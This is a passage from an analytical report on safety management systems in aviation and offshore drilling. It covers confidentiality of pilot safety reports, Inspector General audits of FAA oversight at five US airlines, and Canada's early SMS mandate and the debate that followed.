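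Judge Forester (2008) ruled against Comair in *In re Air Crash at Lexington, KY, August 27, 2006*, holding that giving reports to the plaintiffs under a confidentiality order did not release them to the general public. Holland & Knight explain that the FAA had finished part 193 since the Cali decision, and that the regulation expressly allows disclosure by court order. Forester wrote that Comair should ask the FAA or Congress to change the law if such disclosure endangered safety. AIN (2008) reported that Comair handed over the reports the next month.

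Colgan lost the same argument after the Buffalo crash. The plaintiffs requested all its ASAP reports since 2005, along with records of safety meetings and outside audits. In *Neill v. Colgan Air, Inc. et al*, Judge Skretny (2013) observed that Congress had created a privilege for cockpit voice recordings but not for ASAP reports, and he declined to add one. He ordered Colgan to produce the reports and rejected its privilege claim for the meeting and audit records. An SMS generates many records of that kind, so an airline should expect plaintiffs to obtain its risk assessments too. Trial-court decisions like these do not bind other judges, but Skretny found that federal courts had not followed the Cali decision.

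ASAP programmes remained common after the Lexington ruling. About two-thirds of Part 121 carriers had one in January 2011, and the FAA gave the same proportion in 2015. Comair's pilots did leave their programme, but over discipline. However, these figures don't measure candour, and pilots may still file reports but leave out the details most useful to a lawyer.

### Voluntary reports in a compulsory system

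The 2012 version of section 44735 protected only data that an airline submitted voluntarily. Part 5 then made SMS compulsory, including a confidential reporting system, and the FAA expected larger airlines to use ASAP as that system. Someone seeking the data could therefore argue that ASAP reports were no longer voluntary.

The FAA responded by requiring airlines to keep SMS data but not to submit it, so that any submission remained voluntary. The airlines' trade association and GE supported this approach but thought it did not protect the data enough. The approach also meant the FAA would not automatically receive information it might need to oversee an airline.

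Congress removed much of the doubt in May 2024. The current U.S. Code protects data that an airline submits to the FAA for an SMS, "including a system required by regulation". It also bars other federal agencies from publishing such data when they receive it from the FAA. The change does not cover data that an airline sends directly to another agency, and it does not create a privilege in lawsuits.

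Employees can still have less protection under Part 5 than under ASAP, because Part 5 does not ban employers from using an employee's own report as the basis for discipline. This matters most at small airlines. In the FAA's 2011 report, only 16 of the 38 carriers with 15 or fewer aircraft had any of the four voluntary programmes the report covered.

The legal requirement may also strengthen a union's bargaining position. If an airline relies on ASAP to comply with Part 5 and its pilots withdraw, the airline has to set up another reporting system for them.

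### What the reports reveal

One good measure of ASAP's value would be the share of reports that gave an airline information it could not have obtained otherwise. The FAA could not calculate that share from the records it had in 2009, because inspectors' quarterly summaries to headquarters generally gave the number of reports but not their content, and the reports themselves stayed on the airlines' computers.

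The FAA's 2011 survey offers indirect evidence on whether the protection works. When airlines described the benefits of ASAP, their most common answer, given 16 times, was that it produced safety data they could not otherwise obtain. They gave that answer only once for FOQA. The airlines answered in their own words, so others may have agreed without mentioning it, but these are still opinions from companies that had chosen to run the programme.

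The DOT Office of Inspector General gave an example of how little information from ASAP reports reached the FAA. One airline received 310 reports in a quarter, but the inspectors' summary listed three safety improvements and did not describe the remaining reports. Those reports may have been useful, especially if pilots elsewhere were reporting similar problems, but the FAA could not tell.

The auditors also found that some problems, including altitude deviations and missed checklist items, were reported quarter after quarter, which they took as a sign that the airline's programme was ineffective. That may be right, but repeated reports could also mean that pilots continued to trust the system. Only a measure of how often the errors occurred, such as FOQA data, could distinguish between these explanations.

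Secrecy can itself harm safety. In 2007 the auditors reported that investigators had lost meaningful information about a runway incursion at Chicago O'Hare because the ASAP committee had accepted the report and kept it confidential.

### Sharing data between airlines

A hazard that one airline sees only once or twice may be common across the industry. In 2007 the FAA began the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system (ASIAS) to look for such hazards in data from many sources, including ASAP. By 2009, 13 major airlines were taking part. An executive board had to approve each query, and the results went to a joint government and industry safety team, not to the public. Analysts were using the system to measure known problems but could not yet use it to identify new ones from trends.

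The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) found that the system had improved but still lacked advanced capabilities and gave inspectors only limited access. The Washington Times (2013) reported the auditors' conclusion that most inspectors and analysts did not use the system and that prediction was still "years away". HSToday reported that a follow-up review, which Congress ordered in 2018, found further progress.

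The restrictions on ASIAS help persuade airlines to contribute data, but they make it less useful for oversight. An inspector without access to an airline's data cannot use ASIAS to check whether that airline has fixed a problem.

### SafeOCS offshore

Offshore regulators addressed the same fear by having a different agency collect the reports. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which has no power to regulate drilling, runs a confidential reporting scheme called SafeOCS for BSEE. Companies and workers can report near misses voluntarily. Since 2016, operators have also had to report failures of certain well-control equipment, including blowout preventers, the valves that seal a well in an emergency.

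SafeOCS relies on a federal law that protects confidential statistical data. Without the respondent's consent, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics may use identifiable reports only for statistics, so it cannot give them to BSEE for enforcement or release them under the Freedom of Information Act. The law also protects the reports in lawsuits, where ASAP's protection is weakest, but plaintiffs can still seek an operator's own records.

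The bureau publishes combined results, and its annual reports on well-control equipment have identified leaks as the most common type of failure. These findings can help operators decide which parts to inspect or redesign. BSEE cannot use them to decide which platform to visit, because the promise of confidentiality that encourages companies to report also keeps their names from the regulator.

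## Can the FAA tell whether an airline's system works?

Airlines keep much of their safety data on their own premises, so the FAA has to send inspectors to find out whether an SMS works. Between December 2019 and February 2026, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General published audits of the FAA's oversight of five airlines. The FAA could check that an airline had the required processes, but the auditors found that it often could not tell whether the airline rated its risks sensibly or had fixed the causes of its mistakes. They also found that the FAA sometimes knew about a problem and let it continue.

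### How inspectors use the Safety Assurance System

The FAA uses the Safety Assurance System, a method with its own software, to decide what to inspect at an airline and to record the results. A certificate management office, the team of inspectors responsible for a particular airline, does most of this work. About 60 inspectors managed American Airlines' certificate in 2021.

The office starts with a profile of the airline, including its aircraft, the kind of flying it does and any recent changes. Inspectors enter known risks in the software's Certificate Holder Assessment Tool. Statistical models help the office decide which parts of the airline to inspect first. When inspectors learn of a growing risk, such as a series of engine failures, FAA guidance requires them to record how they will change their oversight.

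Inspectors then work through checklists, which the FAA calls data collection tools. Design questions cover whether the airline's written procedure would control a hazard if employees followed it, and performance questions cover whether employees do follow it and whether it has the intended effect. For the invented airline with the unstable approaches, a design question might be whether the manual specifies who rates the severity of a hazard. A performance question might be whether the number of unstable approaches fell after the airline changed its procedure. An inspector who cannot check something may mark the question "not observable".

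Finally, the office reviews the answers, decides whether the airline must correct anything and updates the risk profile, which it uses to plan the next inspections. A mistake early in this cycle can therefore persist. If nobody records a risk, the software will not rank it highly, and the office may not send anyone to check it.

Inspectors from outside the local office also evaluate each airline about once every five years, or sooner if its risk increases.

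### Correcting violations without penalties

In October 2015 the FAA changed how it responds when an inspector finds a violation. Previously, if a mechanic ignored the repair manual, the inspector would probably have started an enforcement case that led to a letter of correction. Under the Compliance Program, the FAA can instead open a "compliance action", which carries no penalty. The airline finds the root cause of the violation and proposes a correction, and the inspector decides whether to accept it. The FAA still uses fines and suspensions against an airline that is unwilling or unable to correct the problem.

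FAA enforcement actions at American Airlines fell from 572 in 2010–15 to 310 in 2015–20, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks Effective Oversight Controls To Determine Whether American Airlines Appropriately Identifies* (2021). The FAA also opened 516 compliance actions in the second period, so the total rose. Inspectors were still writing up problems, although some of the compliance actions may have covered matters they would once have let pass.

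The argument for this policy is much the same as for ASAP, and a fine also does little to fix a confusing manual. But the policy requires more of inspectors. They can use records to prove that a mechanic skipped a step. To judge the airline's explanation of why he skipped it, they have to understand how the airline works, and someone has to return later to see whether the correction helped.

### What the five audits can show

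When the FAA's oversight of an SMS goes wrong, the airline's processes may be weak, the FAA may be unable to tell that they are weak, or the FAA may see a problem and not get it fixed. Better training would help inspectors recognize weak processes, but it would not help if an office already knows about a violation and tolerates it.

| Airline | Report issued | Were the airline's processes weak? | Was the FAA unable to see problems? | Did the FAA leave known problems unresolved? | Recommendations and FAA response |
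|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegiant | December 2019 | Yes, in maintenance | Partly | Yes | 9: agreed with 8, partly with 1 |
| Southwest | February 2020 | Yes, including risk assessment | Yes | Yes | 11: agreed with all |
| American | October 2021 | Yes, including risk assessment | Yes | In some cases | 7: agreed with 5, partly with 2 |
| SkyWest | July 2025 | Yes, in maintenance | Partly | Yes | 7: agreed with most |
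| United | February 2026 | Not a main finding | Yes | Not a main finding | 6: agreed with most |

The audits examined the FAA's oversight and did not measure accident rates. American had gone nearly two decades without a fatal accident when the report on it came out. The Inspector General chose most of the five airlines after safety incidents, complaints or requests from Congress, so the FAA's oversight of other airlines may be better.

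### Engine shutdowns at Allegiant

Allegiant Air, a low-cost airline that carried about 14 million passengers in 2018, had a series of engine shutdowns, aborted takeoffs and unscheduled landings. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Needs To Improve Its Oversight To Address Maintenance Issues Impacting Safety* examined how the FAA had handled maintenance problems at the airline since 2011. Engines on Allegiant's ageing MD-80 aircraft had shut down in flight 36 times. FAA inspectors had not consistently documented the risks or correctly identified the causes, so the Safety Assurance System could not direct more attention to them.

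The auditors also criticised the Compliance Program. The FAA based it on the idea that the most dangerous operators are those unwilling or unable to comply, whatever the outcome of a particular event. The agency's guidance therefore did not tell inspectors to consider the severity of the outcome when choosing between a compliance action and a penalty. A cooperative airline could receive the same treatment for a violation that nearly caused a crash as for a missing signature.

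In one case, a maintenance contractor failed in 2015 to install a cotter pin, a small fastener that stops a nut from working loose. The industry news service ch-aviation reported that FAA inspectors first proposed suspending the contractor's licence, but regional offices changed this to compliance action. The FAA then closed six of the eight cases before checking that anyone had made the corrections.

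The FAA said its compliance actions at Allegiant had improved safety and generally followed its policy, according to a statement printed in WINK News' *Inspector general report says FAA missed safety risks with Allegiant Air* (2019). That answers only part of the criticism, because the auditors objected to the policy as well as to how inspectors had applied it. By December 2020 the Inspector General had closed six of the nine recommendations. In the three still open, the Inspector General asked the FAA to consider severity, confirm corrections before closing cases and review its training on root causes.

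Most of the period the auditors examined came before the March 2018 deadline for airlines to have an SMS. The Allegiant audit is therefore better evidence about the FAA's cooperative policy than about the agency's ability to judge an SMS.

### Used aircraft at Southwest

The DOT Office of Inspector General began looking at Southwest Airlines after a hotline complaint in early 2018. That April, an engine failure on Southwest Flight 1380 caused the first US passenger death in more than nine years. The office's report, *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines’ Systems for Managing Safety Risks*, mainly concerns two other problems, in which the airline used risk assessments to justify continuing to break a rule.

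Southwest had bought 88 used aircraft from foreign airlines. Before such an aircraft can carry passengers in the United States, someone has to confirm that the aircraft and its repair records meet US standards. The FAA delegates much of this work to private representatives. AirlineRatings' *Audit finds poor FAA oversight of Southwest put passengers at risk* reports that the check should have taken three to four weeks, but that the representatives approved 71 of the 88 aircraft the day they received the paperwork, relying on summaries that Southwest had written.

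By 2019 Southwest had fully inspected 39 of the aircraft and found that 62% had repairs that were undocumented, unverified or not up to standard. The Office of Special Counsel (2022), a federal agency that handles whistleblower complaints, criticised the FAA for letting Southwest do more risk assessments instead of acting at once on the remaining aircraft. The auditors counted more than 150,000 flights, carrying 17.2 million passengers, on aircraft that did not meet US standards.

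In 2018 the FAA also learned that Southwest regularly gave pilots incorrect weight and balance data, which pilots need for a safe takeoff. In both cases Southwest argued that the risk was low. The FAA accepted the argument and the flights continued. Its inspectors did not evaluate the airline's risk assessments because the agency had not given them guidance on how to.

An SMS is supposed to find hazards that the regulations do not cover, but at Southwest it became a way to postpone complying with existing regulations. One of the 11 recommendations asked the FAA to stop airlines and inspectors from using an SMS as a substitute for compliance.

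The auditors also asked FAA staff about the airline's attitude to safety, and 28 of the 46 people they interviewed raised concerns, according to AviationPros' *'Diversion, Distraction and Power'*. Southwest told Claims Journal (*FAA’s Oversight of Southwest Airlines Slammed by Watchdog*, 2020) that it "adamantly" rejected the comments about its culture, had fixed the weight data and had already done extensive maintenance on 80 of the 88 aircraft. Opinions from inspectors who may have been in dispute with the airline are weaker evidence than the inspection results.

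The FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation later reached similar conclusions. It found that the local office had mishandled the response to two accidents in 2019, mismanaged oversight of weight and balance, and wrongly accepted several events into a programme under which airlines disclose their own violations. The Inspector General closed the recommendation on the 88 aircraft in August 2020. In November 2022 the FAA (2022) was still working on other recommendations.

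### Root causes and risk ratings at American

The American audit provides the most detailed evidence of how inspectors judge an SMS. Members of Congress requested it after reports that managers pressed mechanics to take shortcuts. The auditors randomly sampled 60 of the FAA's 516 compliance actions at the airline from fiscal years 2016 to 2020. Those 60 covered 185 violations.

Inspectors had accepted an inadequate root cause in 171 of the 185 cases, or 92%. In 50 of them, the airline gave no cause or just repeated what had happened. For example, when FAA inspectors found untagged aircraft parts on a paper recycling bin and on top of lockers, American replied that the parts had been on the bin and that it could not determine why. In the other 121, the airline blamed human error, such as a supervisor's "complacency", without explaining what had led to the error.

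American did better when mechanics recorded excessive pressure in hot tyres. It found that the maintenance manual did not clearly say that hot tyres may exceed the normal limit. Correcting a manual can prevent other mechanics from making the same mistake, which telling one mechanic to be more careful would not do.

The 92% figure depends partly on guidance the FAA issued in October 2020, after the sample period, that human error does not count as a root cause. Many safety specialists already held that view. The auditors also counted a case as human error if the airline said only that it had "coached and counseled" the employee. But the 50 cases in which the airline gave no real cause, 27% of the sample, would be inadequate under any standard.

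Inspectors also accepted all 394 corrections that American proposed, and closed the case on 20 of them before the airline could have carried them out. In one case, 8 of 19 corrections were still unfinished, some with more than five months to go, when an inspector recorded that the FAA had validated them. The guidance allowed inspectors to close a case early if they scheduled a follow-up inspection. When the auditors asked for the follow-up inspections, inspectors could not find them in the database.

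The risk ratings were no more reliable. American rated 141 of 193 findings, or 73%, as low or very low risk. One involved a mechanic who recorded tyre pressure checks but had never used a gauge. The airline described the possible consequence as failing to track its tyre gauges properly, and rated the risk "very low". It did not mention that an aircraft could take off or land on badly inflated tyres.

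American also flew an aircraft for 877 days with an emergency slide that did not work. The airline classified this under "accident or incident", which produced a moderate rating that a director could approve. Under "airworthiness", which the airline rarely used, the rating could have been serious, and a vice president or someone more senior would have had to review the plan. An inspector has to question the choice of category to tell whether the right person accepted the risk.

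Three FAA inspections of American's SMS in 2020 and 2021 gave very different results. In January 2020, one inspector used a 21-question checklist and found a problem under one question. Between October and December, FAA headquarters told inspectors at every major airline to answer six general questions about progress on SMS, and the inspector at American reported no problems. A team of six inspectors was examining the system at the same time. Using the January checklist, they found problems under 19 of the 21 questions and reported 27 findings.

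The six inspectors divided the SMS among themselves and used the answer boxes to record details that the questions did not cover. Because the team was larger and also used a different method, the comparison cannot show which mattered more. But it does show that a nearly clean inspection report was a poor guide to the quality of American's SMS. The team also criticised its own office for approving some of the airline's inadequate explanations.

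Training was part of the problem. The auditors interviewed 18 maintenance inspectors, 5 of whom had received no training in root cause analysis. Another 6 said their training, in some cases a two-hour computer course, was not detailed enough.

The FAA agreed to improve the training and to stop closing cases early. It resisted three other recommendations, at least in part. It said it had no specific legal power to demand a written root cause, although it could penalise an airline that failed to address root causes. It declined to revise the checklist but offered guidance on using it. It also proposed improving the five-yearly evaluations by outsiders instead of having the local office carry out regular team inspections. The Inspector General objected that local offices examine each SMS every year, so a better evaluation every five years would still leave those annual checks to single inspectors.

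### Repeated violations at SkyWest

The main problem at SkyWest, a regional airline that flies for larger carriers, was that it returned aircraft to service remotely, without a technician on site. The FAA knew about this for more than four years. AVweb's *DOT Watchdog Faults FAA Oversight Of SkyWest Maintenance Practices* also mentions improperly postponed repairs and pilots doing maintenance they were not authorised to do. The FAA had dealt with 26 of 32 issues since 2021, but significant violations continued.

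The DOT Office of Inspector General found in July 2025 that FAA managers had told inspectors to handle violations by a method that was not in the agency's guidance. One recommendation was that inspectors not send general letters in place of formal compliance action letters. Behm (2026), the acting head of the Inspector General's office, told Congress in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* that departing from the guidance can confuse an airline about how serious a risk is.

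Inspectors also sometimes failed to recognise repeat violations. An airline can correct each case without addressing the cause, and only an inspector who reads the earlier files will notice. Turnover made this harder at SkyWest, where managers left without a formal process for handing over open cases.

Delays in getting data from SkyWest slowed the work further, and the auditors asked the FAA to specify what an office should do when an airline takes too long to provide data. The FAA accepted most of the recommendations, but the government's public list still showed all seven as open in May 2026.

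### Staffing and access to data at United

The Inspector General announced the United audit in early 2024, after a series of incidents had led the FAA to increase its oversight of the airline. The audit ran from May 2024 to December 2025. The report, dated 18 February 2026, is mainly about what inspectors could not see.

In July 2025, 33% of the authorised positions in the FAA office that oversees United Airlines were vacant. The office had four inspectors for more than 520 Boeing 737s, according to Gizmodo's *Watchdog Says FAA Lacks Resources to Properly Oversee United Airlines*. Broderick's *Audit Flags Nagging FAA Maintenance Oversight Issues* reports that it had two inspectors for more than 2,000 engines, and that one of them was due to retire in 2026. A six-person inspection like the one at American would need as many people as the office had for United's 737s and engines combined.

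The shortage is partly a planning problem. In an earlier report, the Inspector General had criticised the FAA for not fully relying on the model it had introduced to calculate how many inspectors it needed, according to the repair stations' trade association ARSA. The United auditors again asked the agency to re-evaluate its staffing models.

When the office lacked the staff or travel money for a visit, inspectors sometimes worked by video or from documents instead. The Associated Press reported in Newsday that FAA policy was to postpone inspections that needed someone on site, but managers told inspectors to do them virtually. In 2024, 109 of 273 inspections, or about 40%, were virtual, according to the software company AltexSoft's *Federal Audit Says FAA Short on Inspectors for United Maintenance Checks*.

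The auditors read 33 reports of virtual inspections. In nearly half of them, inspectors had marked at least 50% of the questions "not observable", according to the aviation blog Paddle Your Own Kanoo (2026). The FAA defended the practice as a way to maintain "surveillance continuity" when resources were short.

Inspectors can do some checks, such as reading training records, almost as well from a desk, and a partial inspection can be better than none. But Behm told Congress that the FAA's models for deciding where to inspect next do not account for the extra uncertainty of a virtual inspection. An area that nobody has properly examined may then look safer than it is and receive less attention in the next plan. If the office had postponed the inspection, it would at least have had a record that it was still due.

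Inspectors also had trouble seeing United's SMS data. AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA’s Oversight of United’s Maintenance Practices* reports that they had no remote access to the records, could view them only under supervision and could not take screenshots. Some inspectors did not know they could request the records, according to AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United*.

United had some reason to be careful, because legal protection for safety data has gaps. But an inspector who can't keep a copy of a risk assessment will have a hard time comparing it with the violation that prompted it, or with the airline's rating of a similar case a year earlier. The auditors at American could find fault with the airline's ratings because they had them on file.

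The six recommendations covered staffing, training, guidance on inspections and consistent access to SMS data. The FAA agreed with most of them and promised to act by the end of 2026. Some of its earlier promises were already overdue. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) reported that the agency had not finished acting on the Inspector General's advice, some of it from 2019, about how to examine an airline's SMS and safety data.

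## What happened when Canada required these systems first?

Canada required its airlines to have an SMS almost ten years before the United States did. At the same time, Transport Canada, the federal aviation regulator, moved inspectors from checking aircraft and pilots to checking these systems. Canadians have argued about "SMS" ever since, often without saying whether they mean the requirement or the change in inspections.

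### The mandate

Transport Canada announced in 1999 that it would build its oversight around SMS, and its regulations took effect on 31 May 2005, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Oversight of Air Transportation Safety* (2008). No other aviation authority had such regulations, so the department had no model to copy. The first group consisted of 74 companies, made up of airlines whose aircraft carry 20 or more passengers and the firms that maintain those aircraft. A new airline needed an SMS from the start, but the existing companies had until September 2008 to build theirs in four phases:

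- name an accountable executive and compare existing systems with the requirements
- write the safety plan and set up a process for dealing with incidents
- set up a process for finding hazards before they cause incidents
- add training, quality assurance and emergency planning

The department planned to extend the mandate to small operators, such as air taxis and commuter airlines, in March 2009 and to aircraft manufacturers in December 2010, but it never brought in the small operators. Canada had 2,324 air operators at the time, so the mandate covered only a small fraction of them, including the largest airlines.

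### The 2008 and 2012 audits

The Auditor General's staff finished their first audit in November 2007, before any of the 74 companies had completed the four phases. They examined how Transport Canada was managing the change, not how safe flying was. They found that the department had run pilot projects and written sound procedures, which its inspectors mostly followed.

Canada's aviation regulator had not documented the risks of the transition to SMS or planned how to reduce them, although an SMS requires airlines to do both before a major change. It had moved inspectors' time from traditional inspections to SMS work without measuring how many inspections it was giving up. The number of inspectors and engineers had fallen by 8% in five years. About 15% of them had not completed their required initial training, and another 15% had not completed their refresher training.

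The department also had no good way to tell whether the new approach was working. It tracked accident rates and polls of public confidence, which stood at 96% to 98%, but had no leading indicators. The department agreed with all the recommendations.

The second audit, in April 2012, found that the department was inspecting far fewer companies than it had said it would. Its policy called for a yearly inspection of every aviation company, but about 70% had no inspection in 2010–11, according to a passage an MP read in a debate recorded by openparliament.ca. The department had been selecting companies by risk instead, and it completed only 67% of the inspections it had planned. Michael Ferguson, the Auditor General, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts that this shortfall mattered because the planned inspections were supposed to cover only higher-risk companies and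 activities.

The list was also unreliable. The department had assessed its standard risk indicators for five very large airlines, but often had not done so for about 70 other large carriers and maintenance firms or for some 4,000 small ones. Inspectors had written a plan for only 35% of the inspections the auditors reviewed.

Transport Canada responded by dropping the yearly target. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Chapter 5, Oversight of Civil Aviation* (2013) reports that the department now set an inspection interval of one to five years for each company, depending on its risk. It had also trained 99.2% of its inspectors in the new procedures, up from about 65% at the time of the audit, but more than a tenth of its 881 inspector positions were vacant. A regulator that can visit only three in ten companies each year does better to choose them by risk than to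 promise to visit them all. However, that requires good risk data, and the auditors had just found Transport Canada's data incomplete.

### The critics

Much of the strongest criticism came from government inspectors. Two of their unions and a former Transport Canada official testified at a June 2014 hearing of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Transport, Infrastructure and Communities (*Evidence*, 2014).

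Daniel Slunder led the Canadian Federal Pilots Association, whose members included 382 pilots working as inspectors or accident investigators. He said the department now seldom carried out unannounced inspections, checks of parked aircraft or check flights with pilots, and that its audits had become document reviews and telephone interviews. Inspectors used to learn about problems by talking to a company's pilots and engineers, he said, but now they saw only what someone had entered in its SMS.

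In a union survey, nine in ten inspectors said Transport Canada's version of SMS kept them from correcting safety problems promptly, up from eight in ten in an earlier survey. The inspectors had an interest in the answer because the policy had changed their jobs. Slunder replied that any company with a working SMS would at least investigate if nine in ten employees reported the same problem.

Christine Collins spoke for the Union of Canadian Transportation Employees, which represented most of the other inspectors. She said that companies sometimes had ten weeks' notice of an SMS audit, long enough to fix or hide problems. The committee's chair asked whether it was good for companies to fix problems before a visit. It is, but inspectors learn little from such an audit about how a company operates the rest of the year. Collins also wanted an independent office to protect whistleblowers. Slunder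 described an airline employee who went to Transport Canada after getting no response to SMS reports. Slunder said a manager there told the airline, which fired the employee.

Norman Chalmers, a consultant who had spent 25 years at Transport Canada, called its use of SMS "a social engineering experiment on a huge scale". He knew of no regulatory audit in the previous five years. He also objected that the SMS regulation had barely 300 words, while the department's instructions to inspectors, which most people in the industry had never read, had about 33,000. This left officials to decide what the law required.

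Chalmers accused Parliament of ignoring earlier warnings, including one in 2007 from Virgil Moshansky, the judge who led the inquiry into the 1989 crash of an Air Ontario jet in Dryden, Ontario. That inquiry blamed the crash partly on weak federal oversight, so Moshansky's concern about inspections had a basis other than a union's interest in protecting its members' work.

### The replies

Gerard McDonald, a senior Transport Canada official, told the public accounts committee in 2012 that Canadian-registered aircraft had fewer accidents in 2011 than in any year since 1976. His colleague Martin Eley said that inspectors still examined samples of aircraft to check what they found in a company's system, because "there is still a need to go and kick the tires occasionally". Large airlines also defended SMS, as did the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a union whose members fly for airlines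 in Canada and the United States. Part of the disagreement may arise because ALPA's members use an SMS to report hazards, while inspectors have to judge one from outside.

At the 2014 hearing Jeff Watson, a government MP, quoted the Auditor General's 2012 report, which said that the new approach "allows for more consistent and rigorous surveillance". Ferguson, the Auditor General, had testified that this was the goal of the approach, and his auditors had found that inspectors were not applying it consistently. Watson also said that SMS was the International Civil Aviation Organization's idea, not Transport Canada's, but Canada's rule took effect ten months before the organization adopted its standard for airlines.

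The two sides disagreed about how many inspections took place. Transport Canada had told Parliament it carried out 13,684 traditional inspections in 2010–11, along with 198 audits and 905 of the newer "process" inspections. Collins said there had been no traditional inspections of airlines with an SMS since about 2004. She meant full, unannounced inspections, and believed the department was counting SMS checks as traditional ones. Slunder argued that 250 front-line pilot inspectors could not carry out the 30,000 inspections a year that the department sometimes claimed. The comparison is unfair because the department also employed hundreds of inspectors who were not pilots. Even by the department's figures, the number of inspections had fallen by about a third since 2007, when it was around 20,000.

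### Which change did the critics oppose?

None of the three critics opposed SMS itself. Chalmers called it "a good idea", and Collins wanted every company to have one. Slunder proposed leaving each SMS entirely to the company, with advice from a small branch of specialists at Transport Canada. Most inspectors would go back to making unannounced visits to look for violations of ordinary rules. If they found one that the company's SMS had missed, the department would penalise the company.

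That plan would keep the SMS requirement and reverse the cut in direct inspection. In response, the defenders mostly praised SMS, which the critics had not attacked, and said much less about why unannounced visits had become rare.

However, the cut in inspections was partly a result of adopting SMS. Inspectors had to spend time helping companies build their systems and checking the results, and Transport Canada had not hired more people for this work. The International Civil Aviation Organization had promoted SMS partly because regulators lacked the staff to oversee a growing industry in the old way. A government that adopts SMS for that reason is likely to cut inspections, even if it describes SMS as an added layer of safety.

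Other causes were unrelated to SMS. The number of pilot inspectors had been falling since the 1990s. An industry witness told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Transport, Infrastructure and Communities in 2017 that the aviation safety budget had dropped 25%, from $248.5 million in 2011–12 to $185.5 million in 2017–18. The FAA has also had trouble filling inspector posts, so shortages can occur without Canada's policy.

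The law did not require small operators to have an SMS, but Chalmers said that they too had stopped receiving traditional audits. He said that inspectors instead reviewed the companies' own internal audits. Collins, however, said that direct inspections of companies without an SMS continued.

### First Air flight 6560

On 20 August 2011 a First Air Boeing 737 on a charter flight from Yellowknife hit a hill near the runway at Resolute Bay, in the Canadian Arctic. Twelve of the 15 people on board died. Transport Canada had assessed First Air's SMS and found that it met the requirements. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A11H0002* dates that assessment to September 2009, almost two years before the crash, although Slunder told MPs that it took place "just months before".

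The crew were approaching in cloud. The aircraft was drifting to the right of its course, but on the captain's display it appeared to be turning back. The first officer repeatedly said that they were off course, reminded the captain of the hill and suggested breaking off the approach to sort out the problem, but the captain continued. Company policy required pilots to abandon any approach that was unstable below 1,000 feet, and the aircraft was 44 knots above its reference landing speed and not yet set up to land. The captain called for a climb less than a second before the impact.

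Two other First Air crews had had similar trouble with their navigation instruments that summer. One flight had the same captain as flight 6560, and the other used the same aircraft. The crew of the second flight abandoned their approach, which company rules required them to report. Neither crew reported anything, so the managers who could have investigated the hazard did not hear about it. The captain of flight 6560 had heard about the second incident from a colleague, and mentioned it in the last minute before the crash.

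Transport Canada's assessors interviewed First Air employees in 2009 and found them comfortable with the company's promise not to punish people for reporting. Even if the assessors were right, this did not show that pilots would report a problem when the flight had landed safely.

The company's other ways of finding problems were also weak. Pilots at the Yellowknife base had drifted from standard procedures, for example by shortening their briefings, and managers had not noticed. Pilots knew when someone was checking them and could behave differently on those flights. In 2010 First Air started a programme to analyse flight-recorder data, but it ended its contract with the supplier in 2011 after problems with the data. Nobody was analysing the recordings at the time of the crash.

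It is less clear that more direct inspection would have prevented the accident. Slunder said a modern terrain warning system would have "saved the day", but conceded that the rules did not require one on that aircraft and that an inspector could not have insisted on one. An inspector in the cockpit might also have seen only the pilots' best behaviour.

An inspector could more easily have caught a problem with the company's training. Transport Canada had intended the initial course on cockpit teamwork to last two days, but the company taught it in just over four hours, and instructors had no time for some required subjects. Someone who sat through the course with a copy of the regulations could have seen what was missing. Investigators concluded that the training had not given the crew enough practical help with communication and decisions.

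When it published the report in 2014, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada called on Transport Canada and airlines to reduce the number of unstable approaches that crews continue to a landing (*TSB highlights worldwide problem with unstable approaches*, 2014).

### What the accident figures can show

The accident figures that Canadian officials cited are weak evidence about the effects of SMS. The 2011 record covered all Canadian-registered aircraft, including private ones. Canada had nearly 30,000 registered aircraft in 2007, and many belonged to owners and companies that were not required to have an SMS.

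The fall in accidents also began too early to be credited to SMS. An MP quoted by openparliament.ca said that the accident rate fell by about 25% between 2000 and 2010, but the first airlines did not have to have a complete SMS until September 2008. According to the 2008 audit, the rate had already been falling for ten years. Chalmers attributed the fall to better aircraft, maintenance and training, and to insurers charging unsafe companies more.

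The critics' figures are no stronger as evidence, because their baseline is 2011, which had the fewest accidents in 35 years. Some increase was likely after that even if nothing had changed. Slunder said that Transport Canada's targets allowed for 40 to 50 more accidents in 2014 than in 2011, and an MP read this as planning for flying to become less safe.

The totals quoted in Parliament do not separate airlines that had to have an SMS from small operators that did not, although comparing the two groups would be more useful. Even separate totals would be hard to interpret, because air taxis often fly small aircraft to remote airstrips with little equipment and would probably have more accidents with or without an SMS. A better test would be whether the gap between the two groups changed after 2008. However, large airlines have so few fatal accidents that one crash like First Air's could decide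 the result, and the cut in inspections may have affected both groups. According to openparliament.ca, a witness who defended the new approach at the 2012 hearing admitted that the department had "yet to prove" its success and that doing so would take a long time.

### The 2017 recommendations and after

In June 2017 the transport committee published *Aviation Safety in Canada* (2017), which accepted much of what critics had said about inspection. The committee still recommended extending SMS to all commercial operators, including air taxis, as the Flight Safety Foundation's *Committee Recommends SMS for All Canadian Commercial Operators* (2017) reported. It also recommended that Transport Canada carry out more on-site inspections, starting with companies that had poor SMS audits or complaints from whistleblowers. Transport Canada would thus use SMS audits to help decide where to inspect,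 not to replace inspections. The committee also asked the government to pay for enough trained staff to do the work.

The Safety Board had recommended the same extension in 2016, after a fatal air-ambulance helicopter crash. Canada had originally meant to include air taxis and commuter airlines in 2009, but the rule still did not cover them in 2022. That year the Board again put safety management on its Watchlist, a public list of the most serious problems in Canadian transport. The United States, which started a decade later than Canada, extended its rule to the same kinds of operators in 2024.

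## How did Deepwater Horizon lead to the offshore rule, and what does the rule require?

Like the FAA, the offshore regulator was already working on a mandate when a disaster occurred. The Minerals Management Service, BSEE's predecessor, proposed one in June 2009, ten months before the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The proposal would have required only four parts of API RP 75, the American Petroleum Institute's voluntary standard. After the explosion, the government made the whole standard compulsory.

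### A voluntary standard and a partial proposal

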